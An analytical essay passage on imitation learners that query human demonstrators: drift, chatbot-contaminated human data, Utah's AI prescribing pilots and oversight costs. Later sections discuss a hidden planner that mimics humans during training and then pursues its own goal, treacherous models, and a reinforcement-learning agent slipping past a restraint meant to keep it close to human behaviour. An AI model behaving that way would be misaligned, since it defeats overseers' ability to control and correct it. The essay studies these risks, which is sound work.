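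Few people have a machine do the whole job. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and hasn't let outsiders test its detection tool.

A clerk with a permanent job has more to lose than an anonymous survey participant, so none of these rates applies directly to clerks. But the problem also occurs among people who are paid to teach AI systems. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of the company's thousands of contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do this work.

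An imitator treats every answer as the demonstrator's own, so it would learn partly from the chatbot. Suppose the clerk pays a certain kind of forged invoice once in 10,000 times, the chatbot recommends paying it once in 100 times, and the clerk passes on the chatbot's answer 9% of the time. The clerk and chatbot together pay the forgery at a rate of

$$0.09 \times 0.01 + 0.91 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.001,$$

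or ten times as often as the clerk alone. Cohen's guarantee would still hold, but relative to the pair. The rarer a mistake is for the human, the more a small share of machine answers matters. The share may also be higher than average among queries, since people are most tempted to look for help with hard cases.

Chatbots are also a new source of drift. If the company behind a chatbot releases a new version, every demonstrator who uses it may change at once. Two clerks who consult the same chatbot also no longer give independent opinions. If the imitator is built on the same language model as the chatbot, a query to the demonstrator may return little more than the imitator's own guess, which the imitator then counts as evidence about the human.

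Simple measures to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but they suspected only 4 of the 50 people in the comparison group, so the difference could be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. An employer could instead supply the AI and control when it appears. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators submitted their own judgment and reasons before seeing an AI's analysis, and could then revise them.

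### Drift that the imitator never sees

Cohen and colleagues allow the demonstrator to change, as long as some model describes the change. But their imitator learns only from queries, so if none of its top models predicts the change, it won't make the queries that would reveal the change.

Take invoices on which the supplier's bank details have changed. The imitator has two models of how the clerk handles them.

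- In the steady model, the clerk always holds 90% of these invoices for checking and pays the rest.
- In the slipping model, the clerk holds 90% during the first year and 50% from then on.

The steady model starts with a weight of 0.999 and the slipping model, which is the true one, starts with 0.001. Both make the same predictions during the first year, so the clerk's answers can't shift weight between them. When the clerk changes, the slipping model's weight is still 0.001, however many questions the clerk has answered.

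If α is 0.01, the slipping model is not in the top set, so the imitator has no uncertainty. It holds 90% of the invoices, never asks the clerk about them and never learns that the clerk has changed. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Theorem 2's limit on the chance of losing the true model is 10 here, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

If α is 0.0001, both models are in the top set. Once they start to disagree, the imitator holds an invoice with probability 0.5, pays it with probability 0.1 and asks the clerk with probability 0.4. After about 15 answers, or about 40 invoices, the slipping model becomes the more plausible. The true model still has about a 9% chance of dropping out first, which is within the 10% limit set by Theorem 2. For example, if the clerk happens to hold the first four invoices, the answers look so much like the old behaviour that the imitator dismisses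 the slipping model and stops asking.

A real collection would need a model for every date on which the clerk might change. The weights must sum to 1, so the models for later dates must have smaller and smaller weights. For instance, if a change in month m gets a starting weight of 0.01/m², that weight falls below an α of 0.0001 after about ten months. After that, the imitator no longer checks for this kind of change. Something like this is unavoidable, because Theorem 1 rules out checking for changes at a constant rate forever.

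Other questions may reveal the change indirectly. The imitator may still ask about foreign invoices, and some of its models may link carelessness with those invoices to carelessness with bank details. If so, careless answers about the invoices will shift weight towards models of a clerk who has become careless in general.

### Which version of the person to copy

When the imitator does detect a change, it follows the clerk as they are now. This is right if the clerk has learned something. For example, if fraudsters start imitating a real supplier's letterhead in March and the clerk notices in April, a copy of the clerk from February would keep paying the fraudsters.

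If an expert's skill has declined, an AI that copies the expert perfectly will copy the decline too. If the drop in adenoma detection in the Polish study was real, a perfect copy of the doctors before they had AI would find adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than a perfect copy of the same doctors a few months later.

An employer could keep the earlier version by stopping all learning after the first year. But that copy would still be uncertain about some invoices, and only the clerk as they are now could answer. Routine decisions would then follow the clerk's early judgment and hard ones their later judgment, a combination the guarantee doesn't cover.

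The guarantee still holds if the clerk would have changed anyway, for example because of a new law. But if the clerk loses skill because the imitator has taken over the work, the fairness assumption fails, as it did for the inattentive clerk.

### From one person to a rota

An employer who runs an imitator for ten years will probably have to replace the clerk, and one who runs it day and night needs several clerks working in shifts. The imitator then copies the whole group, which changes how much protection the guarantee gives. If four of five clerks pay a certain forgery once in 10,000 times and the fifth pays it once in ten, the group as a whole pays it about once in 50.

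A model that imitates several people can also do things that none of them would do. Suppose one clerk pays half of every bill in advance and half on delivery, while another pays everything on delivery. A model that learns advance payments and delivery payments separately might pay half in advance, like the first clerk, and then the full amount on delivery, like the second. A model that takes earlier payments into account would avoid this.

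On questions of judgment, the answer can depend on who is asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human ratings that developers use to train language models. When they removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A company that changed which clerks were on its rota could see a similar shift, even if no clerk's own judgment changed.

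A handover at least happens on a known date, so the employer can have the new clerk make every decision for the first few weeks. The imitator then doesn't depend on its models to predict the change. Cohen and colleagues suggest a run of consecutive queries like this when an imitator first starts work, to raise the true model's weight quickly. It helps less when the wrong models behave almost exactly like the true one during those weeks, as the steady and slipping models did for a year.

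### Check queries, practice and old cases

The most direct way to find hidden drift is to send the demonstrator a random share of all decisions, including those on which the models agree. Like the routine decisions that keep a clerk in practice, these checks don't weaken the guarantee, and they cost nothing extra if the clerk is mostly idle.

Suppose the company gets 100 invoices with new bank details each week and sends 1% of them to the clerk at random. Without these checks, the imitator in the example above would never have discovered the change with α at 0.01. With one check a week, the slipping model enters the top set after about six weeks. The two models then disagree, so the imitator starts asking the clerk about 40% of these invoices, and it usually settles on the right model within another day or two.

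Check queries are less effective at detecting small changes. Reliably detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the Polish study, takes about 825 cases in each period, or more than three years per period at one check per working day. The imitator also can't learn a change that none of its models describes, so someone should track whether the clerk's answers increasingly differ from the imitator's predictions.

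Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular periods with the AI switched off to prevent drift, and measure performance with and without it separately. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after the tool arrived. If their decline was real, working without AI part of the time didn't prevent it. The Norwegian doctors did well during a long period without AI, so unbroken weeks of practice may work better than alternate days, though neither study compared the two.

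The clerk's practice also provides data for the imitator. At a minute per decision, an eight-hour day of ordinary invoices produces 480 answers, so one such day a week would collect 825 cases in less than two weeks.

Both methods have the same weakness as the Polish study, because the cases change along with the person. Recorded reference cases avoid this. The employer saves a few hundred cases with the clerk's original answers and has the clerk answer them again a year later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends periodic audits and similar calibration tasks for annotators whose labels drift. Schroeder and colleagues used a simpler version, four test excerpts on which earlier raters had agreed, to check that people understood the task.

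People don't always give the same answer twice, so a few differences don't show that their judgment has changed. Suppose the clerk answers 200 old cases again and 40 answers differ. If 20 went from "hold" to "pay" and 20 went the other way, this is probably ordinary inconsistency. If 30 went from "hold" to "pay" and only 10 went the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. With this much inconsistency, about 430 repeated cases would be enough to detect a six-point change.

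The employer should alter names and amounts in the old cases and mix them with current ones, or the clerk may remember them or take extra care. High scores don't prove that nothing is wrong. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, the people with suspicious keystrokes outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A better warning sign is that different clerks' written reasons start to sound alike, since Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot answers resembled each other more than human ones did.

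The most useful reference cases are invoices that the company has since traced to a real supplier or a forger. The clerk might now pay 30 of these invoices that they used to hold. If the suppliers were real, the clerk has improved, and the imitator should copy the change. If the invoices came from forgers, the employer should keep the old answers and retrain the clerk.

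## Utah's prescribing pilots and other schedules for withdrawing the human

Regular checks on a demonstrator require one to be available, but companies often intend to stop most human review once their AI has done well for a while, as Anthropic did when it changed Claude Code's default. In Utah, two companies that prescribe medicine with AI have public schedules for doing this, which specify numbers of patients.

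Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend parts of state law for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its medical pilots include those of Doctronic, Legion, Nolla Health and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's AI has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. It asks patients about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. Nolla's AI began issuing new prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026, based on a questionnaire and a scan of the patient's face.

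Doctronic's schedule appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed although it is titled a draft. Nolla described its schedule in a blog post, which ABC News quotes in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
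|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month |
| Conditions for moving on | Benchmarks without numbers | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, the state's written approval |

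Progress has been slower than the counts suggest. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason will no longer apply once the first phase ends.

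### What the agreement rate measures

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these handovers overly cautious.

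Nolla's AI needs 95% agreement to move to the next stage. Doctronic's AI would fail that test on one physician's opinion and pass it on the combined figure. But getting a second opinion only on disputed cases cannot lower the score. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

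Chance can also shift the result with so few patients. If physicians agreed with the AI 91% of the time in the long run, they would agree in at least 95 out of 100 cases about one time in ten. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing a proposed decision, so some may have approved out of habit. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

Slides by the State of Utah report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which suggests that many of the disagreements are ordinary differences of opinion. The agreement rate therefore can't reveal a dangerous mistake that happens once in 100 cases, because the same 100 cases would include about eight harmless disagreements. To find such a mistake, someone has to examine each disagreement. Doctronic did this and rated none as more than a "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office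 of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot.

Even this leaves out mistakes that the AI and the physician both make. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

### A hundred cases without a mistake

Suppose Nolla's first 100 patients all do well. If the AI seriously harms each patient with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

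$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 patients, p is 2.95%, so a record with no serious harm shows only that the AI seriously harms fewer than about 3% of patients. An AI that harmed one patient in 50 would have a 13% chance of completing the first stage without an incident.

| Patients without a serious harm | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Chance of missing a one-in-1,000 harm |
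|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

If the AI went on to treat 100,000 people, a harm that occurs in one in 1,000 patients would affect about 100 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients with no such harm, at least 50 times as many patients as in Nolla's first two stages.

These figures assume that the physicians recognise every harmful prescription. If they catch only half, a harmful-prescription rate of nearly 6% is still plausible after 100 cases in which they found no harm. Some harms also take time to appear. Nolla's first stage can be as short as four weeks, which is too little time to discover that a patient had a slowly developing disease instead of acne.

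After the company withdraws the human from most cases, rare harms become even harder to detect. If Nolla's AI issues 2,000 prescriptions a month, physicians will review a random 200. If one prescription in 1,000 is harmful, two patients a month will receive a harmful one, but the sample has only a 19% chance of including either. On average, the AI will issue ten harmful prescriptions for every one in the sample. Physicians will also review every case with a reported side effect, so the harms most likely to go unnoticed are those that patients don't connect with the prescription.

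A company can gather more evidence before it treats anyone. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested its AI on more than 10,000 cases. If the AI made no errors in that many cases, its error rate would be below 0.03%, provided that the cases resembled real patients and the testers knew the right answers. Testers can also look for rare failures deliberately. An outside team that tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave found potential weaknesses that a few hundred ordinary patients might never expose, although the state judged that the safeguards would protect typical users.

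### Withdrawal by count or by uncertainty

Cohen's imitator queries the human when its models disagree, so the human's workload depends on what the imitator has learned. The human's role has no set end date or case limit. Utah's pilots have a similar rule, because Doctronic's AI must refer cases to a human if they are complex, contain conflicting information or fall outside the guidelines. But routine review ends based on how many patients the AI has handled, regardless of which medicines they took.

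Doctronic's AI can renew 191 drugs. If 250 patients each renewed one drug and all the drugs were equally popular, about 51 drugs would never be renewed. In practice, a few common drugs account for many prescriptions, so the number left out could well be higher. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would cover far more drugs, but the signed agreement sets it by number of patients.

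An imitator like Cohen's that had seen 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets would probably still be uncertain about a migraine drug, and would defer to the physician. Unlike a clean trial, its guarantee also covers disasters that have never happened, because it limits how much more likely an event can become than it was under the physician. But the guarantee holds only if the imitator's models include an exact model of the physician, which nobody can arrange in practice. A regulator running a trial, by contrast, can count mistakes without knowing how the AI works.

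Another option is to limit the cases the AI may handle. Legion's pilot, which renews psychiatric medication, accepts only stable patients who already have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. This limit should make serious harm rarer from the start, but the service will also help fewer people.

Doctronic will still need physicians after routine review ends. If the AI keeps handing 28 of every 100 requests to physicians, and they check a tenth of the other 72, they will see about 35. Most of these are handovers, so the company can save most by reducing them. Its co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Without the handovers that physicians considered overly cautious, the AI would hand over about 19 of every 100 requests.

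Utah is in no hurry to make the system less cautious. In its data sheet, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In Cohen's design, the equivalent change is to raise α, which reduces the number of questions but proportionally raises Theorem 2's upper limit on the chance of losing the true model. Doctronic has no such formula, so the only way to learn the effect of less caution is to watch for mistakes again.

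The 250 reviewed patients also provide evidence only about the version of the AI that treated them. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool faced at first. The state could restart the count after each major change, but the review would never end for a product that changes every month.

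### What a physician's review costs

Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore. If a physician earns $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds of work. A three-minute review would cost $7.50, so the company would lose money on every renewal it reviewed in full. Reviewing a tenth of them would cost an average of 75 cents per renewal.

Nolla's discounted price starts at $4.99 a month. Two three-minute reviews would cost $15 at the same wage. According to a company press release, Nolla Health charges $59 a month for an acne app with clinician oversight in more than 40 states, though that price may cover other services. If these guesses about wages and time are roughly right, both companies can sustain their prices only after most of the review ends.

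This gives them a reason to want the human gone, but they also have to weigh the cost of mistakes. Doctronic's malpractice insurance explicitly covers its AI, company officials told Medical Economics (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from its AI's output. The state has promised not to enforce certain licensing and conduct rules while Doctronic keeps to its agreement, but patients can still sue. Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, and the state's slides list later changes to the terms to clarify liability.

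An insurer could work out whether review is worth paying for. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 leads to a claim of $100,000, an average of $10 per renewal. A physician who catches half of these mistakes saves $5 per renewal, less than the $7.50 the review costs. One who catches 80% saves $8, more than the review costs. The insurer therefore has a reason to make sure physicians review carefully, but only for harms that patients discover and can trace to the AI.

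### The case for letting the physician go

Waiting for a physician can also harm people. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets. A video visit with one of Doctronic's own physicians costs $39, nearly ten times as much as an AI renewal. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that people are dissatisfied with long waits and high prices. Fadul would rather dermatologists spend their time on melanoma than on basic acne.

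A fair comparison would also include the care patients get now, which may be hurried. Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks every patient about side effects could do better than a physician who glances at a list of names. If the reviewer then approves nearly everything without looking, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the company is paying for a delay that adds little safety.

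This argument is strongest for renewals that are truly routine. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". About three months in, the state had anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but no robust data. It had planned to measure most benefits in later phases, so it will have to reduce human review before it learns how much patients gain.

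### Rules that require a person

Some rules require human operators regardless of cost. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three driverless vehicles, according to a newsletter quoted by Human Progress. They were concerned about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. They have since loosened the requirement. The robotaxi company Pony.ai reported one operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of that year.

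The ratio makes a large difference to the standing cost. For a fleet the size of Waymo's in February 2026, with the same number of rides and operators at $30 an hour, it would be:

| Vehicles per operator | Operators on duty | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | $12.60 |
| 20 | 150 | $1.89 |
| 43 (Waymo) | 70 | $0.88 |

With one operator for every three cars, the company would spend nearly as much per ride on operators as it would on a taxi driver, if both earned the $15 wage used in the earlier estimate. Lower wages in China don't change the comparison much, because taxi drivers there earn less too.

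A strict ratio provides spare capacity. With one operator for every three cars, the 829 Waymo cars in San Francisco's blackout would have had about 276 people to help them. But the ratio doesn't ensure that those people pay attention, and an operator with only three cars may have nothing to do for hours.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The law classes uses such as hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article tells organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

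Under the Act's original schedule, these duties would start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Article 14 sets no staffing ratio and usually doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article comes closer than a staffing ratio does to requiring overseers to pay attention, but a trained overseer with a stop button could satisfy much of it and still miss most errors.

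A regulator could instead require proof that reviewers catch mistakes. In Utah, for example, the state could secretly add 50 wrong prescriptions to the physicians' queue and block any they approved from reaching a pharmacy. If the physicians caught 45, the state could be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of mistakes like these. Under this requirement, the company would have to keep reviewers who catch mistakes or show that its AI is safe without them.

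## Competing with autonomous agents on price, speed and ability

Most employers are not legally required to keep a person on call, so they will pay for one only if an imitator with a demonstrator is worth more to them than an AI that never asks for a demonstration.

### The human share of the bill

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

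Wages don't fall like this. The demonstrator who served a single imitator in the earlier example still costs 6 cents per decision. Suppose the computing costs another 10 cents, and that an autonomous rival needs the same amount of computing. After t years, the human share of the imitator's cost is

$$\frac{6}{6 + 10/13^{t}}.$$

| | Computing per decision | Human per decision | Human share | Imitator's cost compared with rival's |
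|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 cents | 6 cents | 38% | 1.6 times |
| After one year | 0.77 cents | 6 cents | 89% | 8.8 times |
| After two years | 0.06 cents | 6 cents | 99% | about 100 times |

The ratio between the two systems' costs grows quickly, but the difference stays at 6 cents. A clerk who spends a minute on each invoice costs $1 per invoice, so both systems save the employer nearly all of that dollar. The 6 cents matter more to a company that makes a billion decisions a year, because it would pay about $60 million with a demonstrator and $600,000 without one.

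Pooling delays the problem. If one demonstrator serves 100 imitators, the human costs 0.06 cents per decision, which is 0.6% of the total cost now but half of it after two years.

The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at the slowest of these rates, the human share would reach 86% in two years.

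One reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may be falling faster than costs. Another argued that the price of reaching a given test score leaves out retries, checks and the person who approves real work, and expected the price of work that people can trust to fall much more slowly. If the buyer of an autonomous system also has to pay someone to check it, the imitator's price disadvantage shrinks.

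Many buyers probably still do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Cohen's imitator would also need more computing than its rival, because it consults every model in its top set before each decision. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano warned that this kind of approach could multiply computing costs by the ratio of the treacherous models' combined weight to the true model's weight. With a ratio of 100, a 10-cent decision would cost $10. If computing prices fell 13-fold a year, it would take about 22 months for the cost to return to 10 cents. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At 2¹⁰⁰, reaching 10 cents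 would take about 27 years of price declines at the same rate.

### Ten thousand agents with questions

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

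Suppose each of these agents had been an imitator that asked one question an hour, and each question took two minutes to answer. Answering 10,000 questions an hour would have required about 333 people working without pause. Over the whole run, they would have spent about 29,000 hours answering 880,000 questions. At $60 an hour, that is roughly $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily pay.

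Finding the people would be much harder. Eight-hour shifts would require about 1,000 people who can judge a step in a proof about fluid equations. If only ten were available, working 40 hours a week, they would need 17 months to answer the same questions.

Asking also limits how much an agent gains from faster computers. Suppose an agent needs one answer for each piece of work that now takes it an hour, and someone is always free to answer within two minutes. The agent then spends two minutes in every 62 waiting. An agent ten times as fast finishes the work in six minutes and spends a quarter of its time waiting. An agent 100 times as fast works for 36 seconds and then waits for two minutes. However fast the computer gets, the agent can do at most 31 times as much as it does today, unless it finds something else to do while it waits.

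Few projects use 10,000 agents, but the total number of agents is growing quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough agents, using today's most capable models and working nonstop, to match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If each agent asked one two-minute question an hour, answering the questions would be full-time work for about 5 million to 23 million people. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers, so finding 5 million people to do this is conceivable. With cheaper models, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion employees, and answering the agents' questions would occupy about 270 million people. These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and Li and Bye note that demand for the agents may not keep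 up.

The number of demonstrators needed would stay manageable if the query rate fell fast enough. Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of agents grows at that pace, each agent's query rate has to fall by 78% a year to keep the number of demonstrators constant. Under Cohen's theorem, running an imitator 4.6 times as long lowers the proven limit on its average query rate by only 40%.

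### The demonstrator's ability as a ceiling

A faster or cheaper imitator still aims to do what its demonstrator would do. The mathematics behind the guarantee also limits the imitator's ability. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator is at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action, whether brilliant or disastrous. If a mathematician has a one-in-a-million chance of trying the step that makes a proof work, the imitator's chance is at most two in a million.

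Reinforcement learning can go beyond what a human demonstrator would do. A developer lets the program try many actions and rewards the ones that succeed, so a step that no human would have tried can become the program's usual choice. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without seeing the human games that an imitator would have needed.

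People also learn, so a perfect copy of a mathematician should get better with study as the mathematician would. Cohen's theory allows for this, but an imitator that has watched someone for one year would have to predict what that person would understand after ten. Researchers disagree about whether a program trained only to imitate could do that in practice or would need another way of learning.

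### Copies, groups and tools

An imitator can still do more than its demonstrator by running as many copies. If 10,000 copies of a mathematician's imitator each work for 88 hours at human speed, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years, which is more than any human mathematician gets.

How much running many copies helps depends on how likely each copy is to succeed. Suppose a mathematician has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the key idea in a week. The imitator picks its actions at random with roughly the mathematician's probabilities, so different copies will try different things. With 10,000 copies, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds the idea within the week. If the mathematician's chance is one in a billion, the chance with 10,000 copies is only one in 100,000.

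Copies multiply the chance of a disaster in the same way. If a clerk makes a ruinous payment in one week out of a million, 10,000 copies of the clerk will make at least one in about 1% of weeks. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check each proof, so 9,999 failed attempts can be discarded without harm. Payments can't be tested by trial and error like this, because sending one to a forger does the harm.

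The demonstrator can also be a group. Unlike clerks on a rota, a committee of specialists could discuss each case together, and an imitator of the committee might acquire judgment that none of them has alone. But the committee would have to meet for every query. Five people paid $60 an hour who discuss a question for 12 minutes cost $60 per answer, and the imitator has to wait until all five are free.

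Giving the demonstrator tools is a cheaper way to raise the limit on the imitator's ability. A mathematician is a better demonstrator with a proof checker, as is a clerk with a database of known forgeries. The most powerful tool is another AI. If the demonstrator passes on an autonomous system's ideas, the imitator may become as capable as its autonomous rival, but, as with the clerk who used a chatbot, the guarantee is then relative to the demonstrator and the AI together.

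### Errors that multiply when copies work together

Some tasks are too large for copies of an imitator working separately, so the copies need to cooperate. In one proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, a person takes on a task too big for one human and hands parts of it to copies of an imitator trained on that person. A new imitator learns to act as the whole team does. The person then works with copies of the new imitator, and the process repeats. According to a commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's slides pointed to this method as a way to make imitation competitive.

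The commenter worried that the result could drift further from the human with each round. Another replied that extra rounds are like running one imitator for longer, so the designer can compensate by choosing α more cautiously, with a bounded downside. Cohen thought the bounds for successive rounds should chain together but "would definitely grow".

Christiano's calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose a task combines N imitated decisions, and at each one the chance of catastrophe may be up to 1 + ε times the demonstrator's. Over the whole task, the factor can reach

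$$(1+\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{\varepsilon N}.$$

With a million decisions and ε at one in 100,000, the factor is about 22,000. To keep it near 3, ε has to be about one in a million, or in general about 1/N for N decisions. Christiano thought the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, so a million-step task would need an imitator that had asked on the order of a million questions. The employer could reuse this imitator for other tasks of the same size.

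Cohen agreed that ε probably couldn't be much larger than 1/N. The closest result he had proved was much weaker, because it included a constant factor of about 40 and got worse as the starting weight of the true model fell. If each round of training could make a disaster 40 times as likely, three rounds could make it 64,000 times as likely. Cohen was 75% confident that the problem was in his proof rather than in the algorithm.

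Even a perfect chain of copies might not be safe. One commenter doubted that a huge organisation of copies of one person would act as that person intended, because humans themselves have bad safety properties. Realizability also becomes harder to satisfy with each round, because the team to be copied keeps growing.

### Whether plain imitation is already safe

A safer design could be worth using even if it is slower and less able. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. They co-designed the imitator that asks for help, so they aren't neutral judges of imitation, but their reasoning is easy to check.

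No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and the better the imitator, the less likely it is to make such an error.

Cohen and Hutter reject the argument that an imitator must be able to plan to predict people who plan, and that its planning might then produce a way to seize power. They reply that people plan somewhat lazily, without trying to use every resource in the universe, and the imitator only needs to predict that kind of planning. A plan computed inside the program also does nothing by itself. If the imitator works out what a factory manager would do next, the result is a prediction about the manager, and no part of the program is meant to carry out some other plan.

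Another argument is that the network could contain a hidden planner that predicts humans accurately throughout training, then pursues its own goal once people rely on it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a network must also contain a part that predicts humans, and that during training the planner does nothing except pass along that part's answers. Training adjusts a network to improve its predictions, so it should gradually remove the planner or put those parts of the network to better use. They are less confident in this reply than in their others because it depends on how future networks are built.

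History can't show what an ordinary person would do with the power to rule everyone else, because no one has ever had it. A faithful copy of someone who would become a tyrant could become one too. Cohen and Hutter make a narrower argument, about extinction. Their argument also concerns the imitation of humans as they are, whereas thousands of fast copies working together could have options that no human ever had.

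If Cohen and Hutter are right, their argument also weakens the case for paying a demonstrator to stay on call. An imitator that learns from recordings and never asks for help would be about as unlikely to cause extinction as one that asks, and in the earlier example it would cost 6 cents less per decision. The demonstrator would still help prevent smaller disasters, such as paying a forger or driving past a school bus. People sometimes cause these, and an imitator may cause them more often in unfamiliar situations.

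### Using the imitator to restrain a more capable agent

Today's leading systems combine imitation with reward-seeking. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it more capable, with a penalty for departing from what the base model would do. The penalty is larger for actions to which the base model assigns a lower probability.

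The paper shows that this restraint can fail when the base model is uncertain. Suppose a trusted clerk would never pay the same invoice twice. One model of the clerk gives a double payment zero probability, and another, equally plausible model gives it 2%. An ordinary predictor averages them and gets 1%. The agent will then pay twice if its reward for doing so outweighs the penalty for taking an action with 1% probability.

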